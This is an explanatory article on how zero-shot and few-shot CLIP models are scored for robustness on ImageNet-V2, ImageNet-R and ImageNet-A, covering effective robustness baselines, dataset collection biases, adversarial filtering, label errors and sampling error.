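# Zero-shot and few-shot CLIP under distribution shift: accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

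## What are zero-shot and few-shot CLIP, and how is robustness scored?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million images and their captions, and it can sort photographs into categories given only the categories' names. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from photographs labelled by hand, very often from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes such as goldfish, lemon and toilet paper. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. A model's *ImageNet accuracy* is the share of validation images for which its top prediction is correct.

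A classifier that does well on those 50,000 images often does worse on other pictures of the same things. Researchers call the cause a distribution shift, which means that the test images come from a different process than the training images. Three variants of ImageNet have become standard tests for this. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on a test set like these.

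CLIP drew attention because, without training on any labelled ImageNet photographs, it did far better under distribution shift than ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. Training on a few labelled photographs per class raises its ImageNet accuracy further. It is less clear whether this also helps under distribution shift, and the answer depends partly on how robustness is scored.

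### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. A final linear projection gives image and text vectors the same number of entries, so CLIP can compare a picture with a sentence directly. It uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after both are scaled to length one. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

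CLIP trains on batches of N images and their N captions. The loss measures how well the model picks out each image's caption from the N captions, and each caption's image from the N images. Training therefore raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairings, which makes the objective contrastive. CLIP used very large batches, with N = 32,768.

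The team chose the matching task because it was more efficient than the alternatives they tried. They first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a crude baseline that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing the baseline's objective with the matching task made learning another four times as efficient. To collect training data, the team searched the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The training did not use ImageNet's labels.

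CLIP is a family of models with different image encoders, or *backbones*. Some are ResNets, an older convolutional design. Others are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. ViT-B/16, for example, is a base-sized Vision Transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. The strongest backbone, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, is larger and was trained for one extra pass through the data at a higher image resolution. Accuracy differs considerably between backbones, so a few-shot result is hard to interpret without the zero-shot score of the same backbone.

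### Classifying with words alone

Zero-shot CLIP turns the matching task into a classifier. Suppose there are *k* classes. For each class *j*, write a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and pass it through the text encoder to get a vector $w_j$. Pass the photograph through the image encoder to get a vector $f$. The predicted class is the one whose phrase lies closest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j} \cos(f, w_j)$$

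Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, write the same rule with probabilities. They divide each cosine by a temperature $T$ that CLIP learned in training, exponentiate, and normalise so that the *k* values sum to one:

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/T)}$$

The temperature makes the probabilities sharper or flatter and leaves the ranking of the classes alone.

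Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that CLIP has not been trained on any labelled images from the task at hand. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising categories that a model had never seen in training. CLIP doesn't meet that older definition for a category such as dogs, because its training data included many captioned images of them.

The text vectors do more than name the classes. A linear classifier holds one weight vector per class, multiplies each with the image's features, and picks the class with the highest product. Zero-shot CLIP does exactly this. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, make it explicit by placing the text vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $W_{\text{zero-shot}}$, so that the class scores are

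$$f^{\top} W_{\text{zero-shot}}$$

The text encoder thus generates the weights of a linear classifier from sentences. One can also learn such weights from labelled photographs, by logistic regression on the features of the frozen image encoder. Both classifiers are linear and use the same image encoder, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the weights came from better than most comparisons in this field.

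For the Vision Transformers, Radford and colleagues fitted their trained classifier to the features just before the final projection, whereas the zero-shot classifier uses the features just after it. But the projection is linear, and scaling an image's vector to length one multiplies all its class scores by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore also a linear classifier on the earlier features, and one the regression could have learned. If the trained classifier does worse on paintings than the zero-shot one, the image features cannot be the reason, because the same features allow weights that do better.

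### Few-shot adaptation and the usual protocol

Few-shot adaptation changes CLIP or adds parts to it, using a small, fixed number of labelled training images per class. One *shot* is one such image for each class. With *m* shots and *K* classes, there are *n* = *mK* training images (notation from Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025, *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*), so 16-shot ImageNet has 16,000 images, about 1.2% of the full training set. Some methods learn a new linear classifier, others learn vectors that replace the words around the class name, others attach a small module, and others retrain part or all of the image encoder.

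Most of this work follows the same procedure. Zhou and colleagues trained with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, tested on the full test set, and reported the average of three runs. To measure robustness, researchers train on ImageNet alone and then run the resulting model unchanged on the shifted sets. For example, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) trains on 16 images from each of the 1,000 classes and tests on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. *MSGCoOp* (2025) uses the same four sets and 16 shots, and allows no extra tuning for the shifted sets. Researchers also use these sets to test other kinds of adaptation. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), for instance, scores methods that adjust CLIP during testing, which the few-shot protocol does not allow.

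Some low-data studies use other shot counts. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) trains on 1, 5 and roughly 13 images per ImageNet class and averages results over five shifted sets.

One weakness of the protocol is how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. With only 16 images per class, there are no labelled images to spare for this choice. Wang and colleagues point out that many earlier few-shot methods used a separate labelled validation set, or even the test set, which inflates the results. When they retrained CLIP's image encoder on 16-shot ImageNet, the last checkpoint had the highest accuracy on the training images, but the checkpoints from epochs 3 to 7 did better on ImageNet and especially on the shifted sets. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two published methods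 may therefore reflect differences in tuning more than differences between the methods.

Many papers call ImageNet accuracy "in-distribution" and accuracy on the shifted datasets "out-of-distribution". Wortsman and colleagues avoid both labels because zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is no more in-distribution for it than the shifted datasets are.

### Why shifted accuracy needs a baseline

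Accuracy on the shifted test, the obvious score for robustness, can be misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two hypothetical models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The first model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher shifted accuracy, but it lost 14 points under the shift, while the first lost only 5.

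The size of the accuracy drop is also a poor measure of robustness, because more accurate models lose slightly less even when nothing has been done to make them robust. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and tested models spanning about a decade of research on it. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNet-V2, a drop of 12.5 points. The best model of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop of 10.7 points. A useful score has to take a model's accuracy on the new test set and subtract what an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get there.

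Taori and colleagues worked out that ordinary level by running 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. Some conditions were *synthetic* shifts, which alter existing pictures with effects such as noise or blur. Others were *natural* shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source, as ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A do. The baseline comes from the 78 *standard* models, which were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class training set, without any technique aimed at robustness.

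On a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the standard models fall close to a line. For ImageNet-V2 the fit is nearly perfect, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding; it is 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of household objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 for a video set whose categories match ImageNet's badly. The line is straightest if one first puts both accuracies on a logit scale, where

$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

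This scale stretches the two ends of the range. A step from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of a model's remaining errors and counts for much more than a step from 50% to 51%. The baseline β then satisfies

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

with the slope *w* and the offset *b* fitted by linear regression on the standard models. *Effective robustness* is what a model *f* scores beyond the baseline:

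$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

A standard model falls on the line, so its ρ is about zero. When a shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A do with 200 each, Taori and colleagues compute ImageNet accuracy on those same classes.

Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a toy model, with the warning that nobody should take it for the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give every classifier a single number *s* for its skill. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over a test set, accuracy comes to

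$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A second test set has its own μ and σ, but the classifier's skill *s* stays the same. Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy gives a linear function of *s*, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. The logit transform has much the same shape as the inverse of Φ, so either one straightens the plot. Under this account, a single skill number determines a classifier's accuracy on both sets. A model well above the line does not fit the account, because it is more accurate on the shifted images than its ImageNet accuracy implies.

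Very few models in the testbed achieved that. Most techniques meant to improve robustness worked on synthetic shifts but helped little or not at all on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. Among models more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5, and one trained on 300 million Google images was slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the same line, so a small training set alone does not make a model effectively robust.

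Effective robustness has a loophole. A technique can raise ρ by ruining ImageNet accuracy, because the baseline then drops faster than shifted accuracy does. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with *relative robustness*, the plain change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model *f* into model *f′*:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

This loophole occurs in practice. On one set of video frames, networks trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to pixels had an average ρ of +6.7 points. For the ResNet-50s among them, average τ was −8.5, meaning that on average they got fewer of the frames right than the ordinary network did.

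### A worked example on ImageNet-V2

ImageNet-V2 has a published trend simple enough for hand calculation. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the raw percentages:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2. With a linear classifier fitted to all of ImageNet's training images, they report that the same image encoder scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-V2.

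For the zero-shot model, the trend predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4, and the actual accuracy of 70.1 is 5.7 points higher. For the fitted classifier, it predicts 1.11 × 85.4 − 20.2 = 74.6, and the actual accuracy of 75.9 is 1.3 points higher.

| | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear classifier fitted to ImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
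| Trend's prediction for ImageNet-V2 (%) | 64.4 | 74.6 | +10.2 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +5.7 | +1.3 | −4.4 |

Fitting the classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 5.8 points but lowered its effective robustness by 4.4 points, because an ordinary model with the same 9.2-point gain on ImageNet would have gained about 10 points on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the shifts, and the fitted classifier lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

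This is the author's own rough calculation from figures in the two papers. The trend is linear in accuracy, not in logits. Recht and colleagues fitted it to models with ImageNet accuracies between 21% and 83%, so 85.4% is slightly above that range.

This affects the two columns differently. Near 78%, the straight line and the logit baseline of Taori and colleagues agree almost exactly, judging by a ResNet-152 that appears in both papers, so the +5.7 should hold up. At higher accuracies, the two baselines diverge. A network with 86.4% on ImageNet scores 78.0% on ImageNet-V2, and Taori and colleagues put its effective robustness at 0.97. That implies a logit baseline of about 77.0, while the straight line gives 75.7. A correction of that size would reduce the fitted classifier's +1.3 to about zero.

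The fall in effective robustness is more certain. Comparing two models cancels the line's offset, so the slope is the only part of the line that affects the fall. Recht and colleagues give a 95% interval for the slope of 1.07 to 1.19. Across that interval the fall ranges from about 4.0 to 5.1 points, and the logit baseline would make it somewhat larger. Sampling error is at most one point either way for a test set of 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the fall.

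The baseline is also open to doubt, because the standard models were trained only on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web. Singh and colleagues leave CLIP out of their own set of standard models because it is unclear which test sets count as shifted for a model trained on such data.

The usual test for improved robustness also needs adjusting for CLIP. Taori and colleagues, and later Singh and colleagues, credit an intervention with improving robustness only if ρ and τ are both positive. By the straight-line figures, the fitted classifier meets this standard on ImageNet-V2, with ρ at +1.3 and τ at +5.8, even though it has lost about three quarters of zero-shot CLIP's margin above the line. The test works for a model that starts on the line, but zero-shot CLIP starts well above it. Evaluating any few-shot method therefore requires comparing ρ before and after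 adaptation, along with the change in accuracy under shift.

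## What do ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each test?

All three test sets use ImageNet's class names with new images, but some differ from ImageNet much more than others. A typical ResNet loses about 11 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-50 loses 56 points on ImageNet-R and gets almost nothing right on ImageNet-A. Much of the difference in these results comes from how researchers collected the images, and for ImageNet-A the collection method also affects which models look robust.

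### ImageNet-V2: the original procedure, repeated

Recht and colleagues wanted a test set as close as possible to ImageNet's validation images. They searched Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and took only pictures uploaded in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the candidates. Each worker saw the definition of one class and a grid of 48 pictures, and selected every picture that showed that class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.

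The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the team could measure their selection frequencies. For each class, the team estimated the distribution of these frequencies and drew ten new images to match it. If 40% of the goldfish images in ImageNet had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. The team then removed wrong images by hand, which left a test set of 10,000.

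Models typically scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original validation images. The new images seem to be harder, despite the effort to match them to the originals. Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. Researchers had also tuned their models against the same validation images for years, but if overfitting had caused the drop, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, and they gained slightly more.

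Two other versions of the test set, drawn from the same pool, show how much image selection affects accuracy. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on ImageNet for images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher for the ten most-selected images per class. On the matched version, which papers normally call ImageNet-V2, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels in all three versions had passed the same checks, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points, about as much as it varied among nearly all the convolutional networks published since AlexNet.

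### Why the matched images are harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, while coins in pile B are fair. If you flip each coin ten times and keep only the pile B coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand, their records will match those of pile A exactly. But the coins you kept are still fair, and would average about five heads in ten more flips. You can't tell this from the recorded flips, because you used them to select the coins.

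A selection frequency based on ten workers is noisy in the same way. The Flickr pool probably contained many poor examples of each class, whereas ImageNet's images had already passed a strict vote. If a Flickr image and a validation image both get eight votes out of ten, the Flickr image's score is more likely to be too high by chance. Matching images on these measured frequencies therefore produces a set whose true selection frequencies are lower than the validation set's.

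A small model makes this exact. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Suppose *s* follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. Beta distributions are flexible curves between 0 and 1, and the extra 1 shifts this one towards higher values. With perfect readings, the matching rule would accept each Flickr image with a probability proportional to *s*. With readings from *n* workers, *k* of whom select the image, the rule accepts it with a probability proportional to *k* + α. The average of *k* is *ns*, so the image's overall chance is proportional to *ns* + α. The constant α does the damage, since it lets in some images that workers would almost never select. The resulting test set is a mixture of the two distributions:

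$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new set follows ImageNet's distribution and 29% follows the unfiltered pool's. Adding workers would shrink the 29% but never bring it to zero.

The real data fit the model. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image and measured an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. In the original measurement, ImageNet-V2 was slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Both figures rose, probably because the new study screened its workers, but the order also reversed. The team found the same bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

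They then estimated how models would score if ImageNet-V2 had ImageNet's true selection frequencies. Reweighting the images by the new votes cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. That estimate still contains some of the bias, because even 40 votes are noisy. A standard statistical correction brought the gap to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on modelling choices, so it is safer to claim only that selection explains at least half of the drop, which even the crudest estimate supports.

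Some of the remaining gap may have similar causes. Some workers accept more pictures than others regardless of class, and the model does not include this difference. ImageNet's images have also passed two rounds of voting, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new images have passed one.

Effective robustness is still a valid measure on ImageNet-V2 despite this, because the standard models that supply the baseline are tested on the same slightly harder images. But the test now measures something a little different, since ImageNet-V2 mostly contains the same kind of photograph as ImageNet, with more of the cases that people find doubtful. Accuracy on it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new kind of image.

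### ImageNet-R: what the annotators had to leave out

ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The images came mostly from Flickr, through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" that combined a class name with a word like "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" or "video game". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the true examples, then graduate students checked the labels and removed images that showed more than one class. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so an average over the two sets counts some drawings twice.

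The choice of classes makes the task easier in some respects. The team avoided classes that are hard to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also preferred things that people often depict. For example, they included strawberries partly because pictures of them are easier to find than pictures of radiators.

In these 200 classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 36.1% of the renditions. The most likely reason is that such networks rely on texture. A plush lion has roughly the shape of a lion but not its fur. Hendrycks and colleagues found support for this when they trained networks on distorted copies of ImageNet's photographs. Their best combination of distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 46.8%. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images, collected in much the same way as ImageNet,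 raised it only to 37.2%.

Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, but "The Many Faces of Robustness", which introduced the benchmark, did not count this as a fair comparison because Instagram is full of drawings and toys. The same doubt applies to CLIP, whose web data also contain such renditions.

ImageNet itself contains a few renditions. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and marked 410 renditions among the 31,448 images with a single valid class. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, lost 9.8 points of accuracy on these renditions, and SigLIP, trained on image-text pairs like CLIP, lost 3.7. These drops are far smaller than those on ImageNet-R. A classifier trained on ImageNet has therefore had a few renditions in its training data, though probably too few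 to learn much from.

A single ImageNet-R score combines results on very different kinds of images. A photograph of a bronze dog has natural light and depth, which a tattoo of a dog lacks. A method could improve on toys and get worse on sketches while its overall score stays the same.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that defeated ResNet-50

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. The team built it by *adversarial filtering*, keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. They picked classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and left out classes that were rare, overlapped, or had changed in appearance since 2012, such as the iPod.

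The ImageNet-A images came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife photographs. The team filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks. One had received extra training on the dataset's 200 classes, and the other was a standard ImageNet network restricted to those classes. Each network classified ten crops of each image. The team dropped an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%.

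For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, and the filter left 8,925, or 11%. Many of these produced the same wrong answer, so the team kept at most 15 images for each pair of true and predicted classes, which left 1,452. Graduate students then chose 80 clear photographs that showed a single class, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. The team could have picked hundreds more with more time.

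People can recognise most images in ImageNet-A, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their own students' accuracy at about 90%. Ordinary classifiers also reach at least 90% on ImageNet's photographs of the same classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. While looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues saw networks confuse backgrounds with objects. For example, wood in a picture led networks to predict a nail, and a hummingbird feeder led them to predict a hummingbird. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

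### What the filter does to comparisons

Adversarial filtering makes a test hard for all models, but hardest for the model used to filter it and for models that make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 out of 100 photographs, and a researcher keeps only the ten that the first one missed. The first classifier now scores 0%. The second scores 20% if it missed eight of those ten, and 70% if it missed only three. Both were equally accurate before the filtering, so the difference in their scores depends entirely on how much their mistakes overlap.

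*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect. In its tests, AlexNet scored 56.2% on ImageNet and 1.75% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet but only 0.2% on ImageNet-A, which is worse than random guessing among 200 classes. These results don't show that AlexNet is the more robust network.

The newly trained ResNet-50 is more informative because the filter never used its weights. It scored only 2.2%, so the filtered images expose weaknesses that ImageNet-trained networks share. Less similar networks do better. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 28.2% for a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet, whose training images were heavily distorted.

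Filtering ImageNet-A with ResNet-50 matters for CLIP because the baseline for effective robustness comes from standard ImageNet models, many of them close relatives of ResNet-50. Taesiri and colleagues report 71.3% on ImageNet-A for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, and 9.6% for an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP was trained on different images with a different objective, so it probably makes different mistakes. Part of its lead may therefore come from the choice of filter. It is hard to say how much, because nobody has collected the same photographs without the filter.

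Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in seven existing test sets that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed and shifted views. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports an effective robustness of −3.7 points on this benchmark for 22 zero-shot image-text models. Wrong labels account for some of the deficit. Correcting them raised the figure to +2.1, but many of the corrections relied on AI judges. On the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, where people had relabelled every image, the figure was −12.5 before correction and −8.4 after. How robust a model family looks can therefore depend on which model was used to select the images.

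Comparing zero-shot CLIP with a few-shot version of the same backbone avoids most of this problem, since neither model was used for the filtering. But if training on ImageNet photographs makes CLIP's mistakes more like those of other ImageNet classifiers, that change will lower its accuracy more on ImageNet-A than on an unfiltered test.

### Small objects and busy backgrounds

The filter for ImageNet-A kept images that were misclassified, whatever the cause, so later researchers had to work out what makes them hard. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compared them with ImageNet's images and found that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller and their backgrounds more cluttered or unusual. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on a shore.

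To test whether this explains the failures, Li and colleagues had volunteers crop each image to the labelled object. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger, because the network enlarges the crop to its usual input size. When Li and colleagues kept the objects at roughly their original size, accuracy reached 16.9%. They attribute the 16.9% to removing the background and the other 8 points to the larger object.

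The filter had forced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, so almost any change to the images could only raise it. The gains of other networks are better evidence of what cropping does. It raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a larger network, from 5.9% to 34.8%, and that of the strongest network tested, an EfficientNet, from 44.7% to 59.6%. Background and object size clearly matter, but the EfficientNet still failed on about 40% of the cropped images.

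Accuracy on ImageNet-A also depends on which part of the image a network sees. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each image and cut out its centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.6%. They also compared a network's chance of a right answer at nine positions in the image. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 5 points or less on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. A network can therefore improve on ImageNet-A just by focusing more on the centre of the image.

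Zooming in on the centre of the image improved every ImageNet-trained network tested, but it did not help CLIP, even on ImageNet-A. The paper suggests that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. If so, small objects account for much of ImageNet-A's difficulty for a ResNet, but less of its difficulty for CLIP.

### Wrong and missing labels

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. With corrected labels, SigLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.0 points, while classifiers trained on labelled images gained at most 1.2. This may be because networks trained on ImageNet learn its labelling habits as well as its objects. If so, the original labels understate the accuracy of zero-shot models relative to models trained on ImageNet.

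The same team estimated a minimum number of wrong labels in each shifted set. They looked only at images on which two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of such images, judged by the new labels. On ImageNet-V2, it disagreed with the official label for 11.2%. The team attributed the excess to wrong labels, which gives at least 436 images, or 4.4% of the set. The same calculation gives at least 1.5% for ImageNet-R and 5.8% for ImageNet-A. The estimates depend on the two models being as reliable on the shifted sets as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its photographs were chosen to fool networks.

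In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) relabelled all of ImageNet-V2 by hand. They found at least two valid labels for 47.9% of the images and none for 1.3%. The test accepts only one label per image, even when several are right, as in a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the ImageNet-V2 drop to images that fit more than one label. This explanation requires ImageNet-V2 to contain many more of these images than ImageNet, and the evidence for that is mixed. An earlier study cited by Anzaku and colleagues, based on a sample of 1,000 images, put the shares at 34.4% for ImageNet-V2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. That difference could account for at most about 4 points of the drop, even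 if models got every extra image wrong. The 47.9% figure suggests a wider difference, but it isn't directly comparable with the one-third reported for ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators marked only objects that stand out at first sight.

Adversarial filtering should raise the share of wrong labels, because a classifier that correctly identifies a mislabelled image is still counted as wrong. Guo tested this by running ImageNet-A's filter, with one ResNet-50, on 10,000 relabelled validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Of these images, 6.5% had wrong labels, compared with 24.1% of those that passed the filter.

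The finished ImageNet-A is much cleaner than that. One annotator, who saw no model predictions, checked 200 of its images for Guo and could decide on 140. Of those, 10% had wrong labels (95% interval 5% to 16%). The graduate students who made the final selection had apparently removed most of the errors that the filter let through. The estimate is still uncertain, because the 60 undecided images could put the true share of wrong labels in the sample anywhere from 7% to 37%. Two AI judges together caught only one of the errors that the annotator found.

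Li and colleagues removed 127 images from ImageNet-A as unusable, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. Errors on this scale matter less at the accuracies typical of few-shot CLIP than they would near the top of the range, where even a perfect classifier might score only about 90%.

### Scoring over 200 classes

ImageNet-V2 covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover 200 each, though not the same 200, and evaluators usually restrict the model's predictions to those classes. They compute zero-shot CLIP's text vectors for only the 200 class names, and ignore the other 800 scores from a few-shot classifier trained on all 1,000 classes.

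Restricting the choice to 200 classes can only raise accuracy. If the true class scores higher than the other 999, it also scores higher than the 199 that remain, and some wrong answers are no longer available. Random guessing improves from 0.1% to 0.5%. In Guo's rerun of the ImageNet-A filter, the ResNet-50 misclassified every crop of 6.9% of the images when choosing from all 1,000 classes, and of 2.3% when choosing from 200.

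In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 75.0% on ImageNet and 87.7% on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R score is higher because CLIP had only 200 classes to choose from instead of 1,000, and the test's designers had picked classes that are easy to tell apart. It doesn't mean that CLIP recognises embroidery more easily than photographs. To measure the drop fairly, you need ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes, but few-shot papers usually print the 1,000-class figure beside the shifted scores.

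Averages over shifted test sets often also include ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white drawings from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ObjectNet has 18,574 photographs from 113 of those classes. Crowd workers took the photographs, following instructions about background, rotation and viewpoint. An average that mixes 1,000-class and 200-class scores is hard to interpret as an accuracy, but it is still useful for ranking methods tested on the same sets.

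### How large is the sampling error?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ImageNet-A at 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/7,500), or 1.1 percentage points either way. The table gives the margin for each set at a plausible accuracy for CLIP.

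| | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Lower bound on wrong labels, from Volkov and colleagues (%) | 4.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy assumed for the margin (%) | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| 95% margin (points either way) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

These margins apply to one model's score. The margin on the difference between two scores near 50% would be larger, about 1.6 points, if each model were tested on a separate sample of 7,500 images. But researchers run both models on the same images, which makes the margin much smaller because only images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference.

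Suppose a few-shot method and zero-shot CLIP differ in this way on 600 of ImageNet-A's images, and the few-shot method is right on 330 of them. It leads by 60 images, or 0.8 points, with a margin of about 1.96 × √600/7,500, or 0.64 points. The gain is therefore distinguishable from zero, even though it is smaller than the margin on either model's own accuracy. If the two models had differed on 2,000 images, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the same lead would not be distinguishable from zero.

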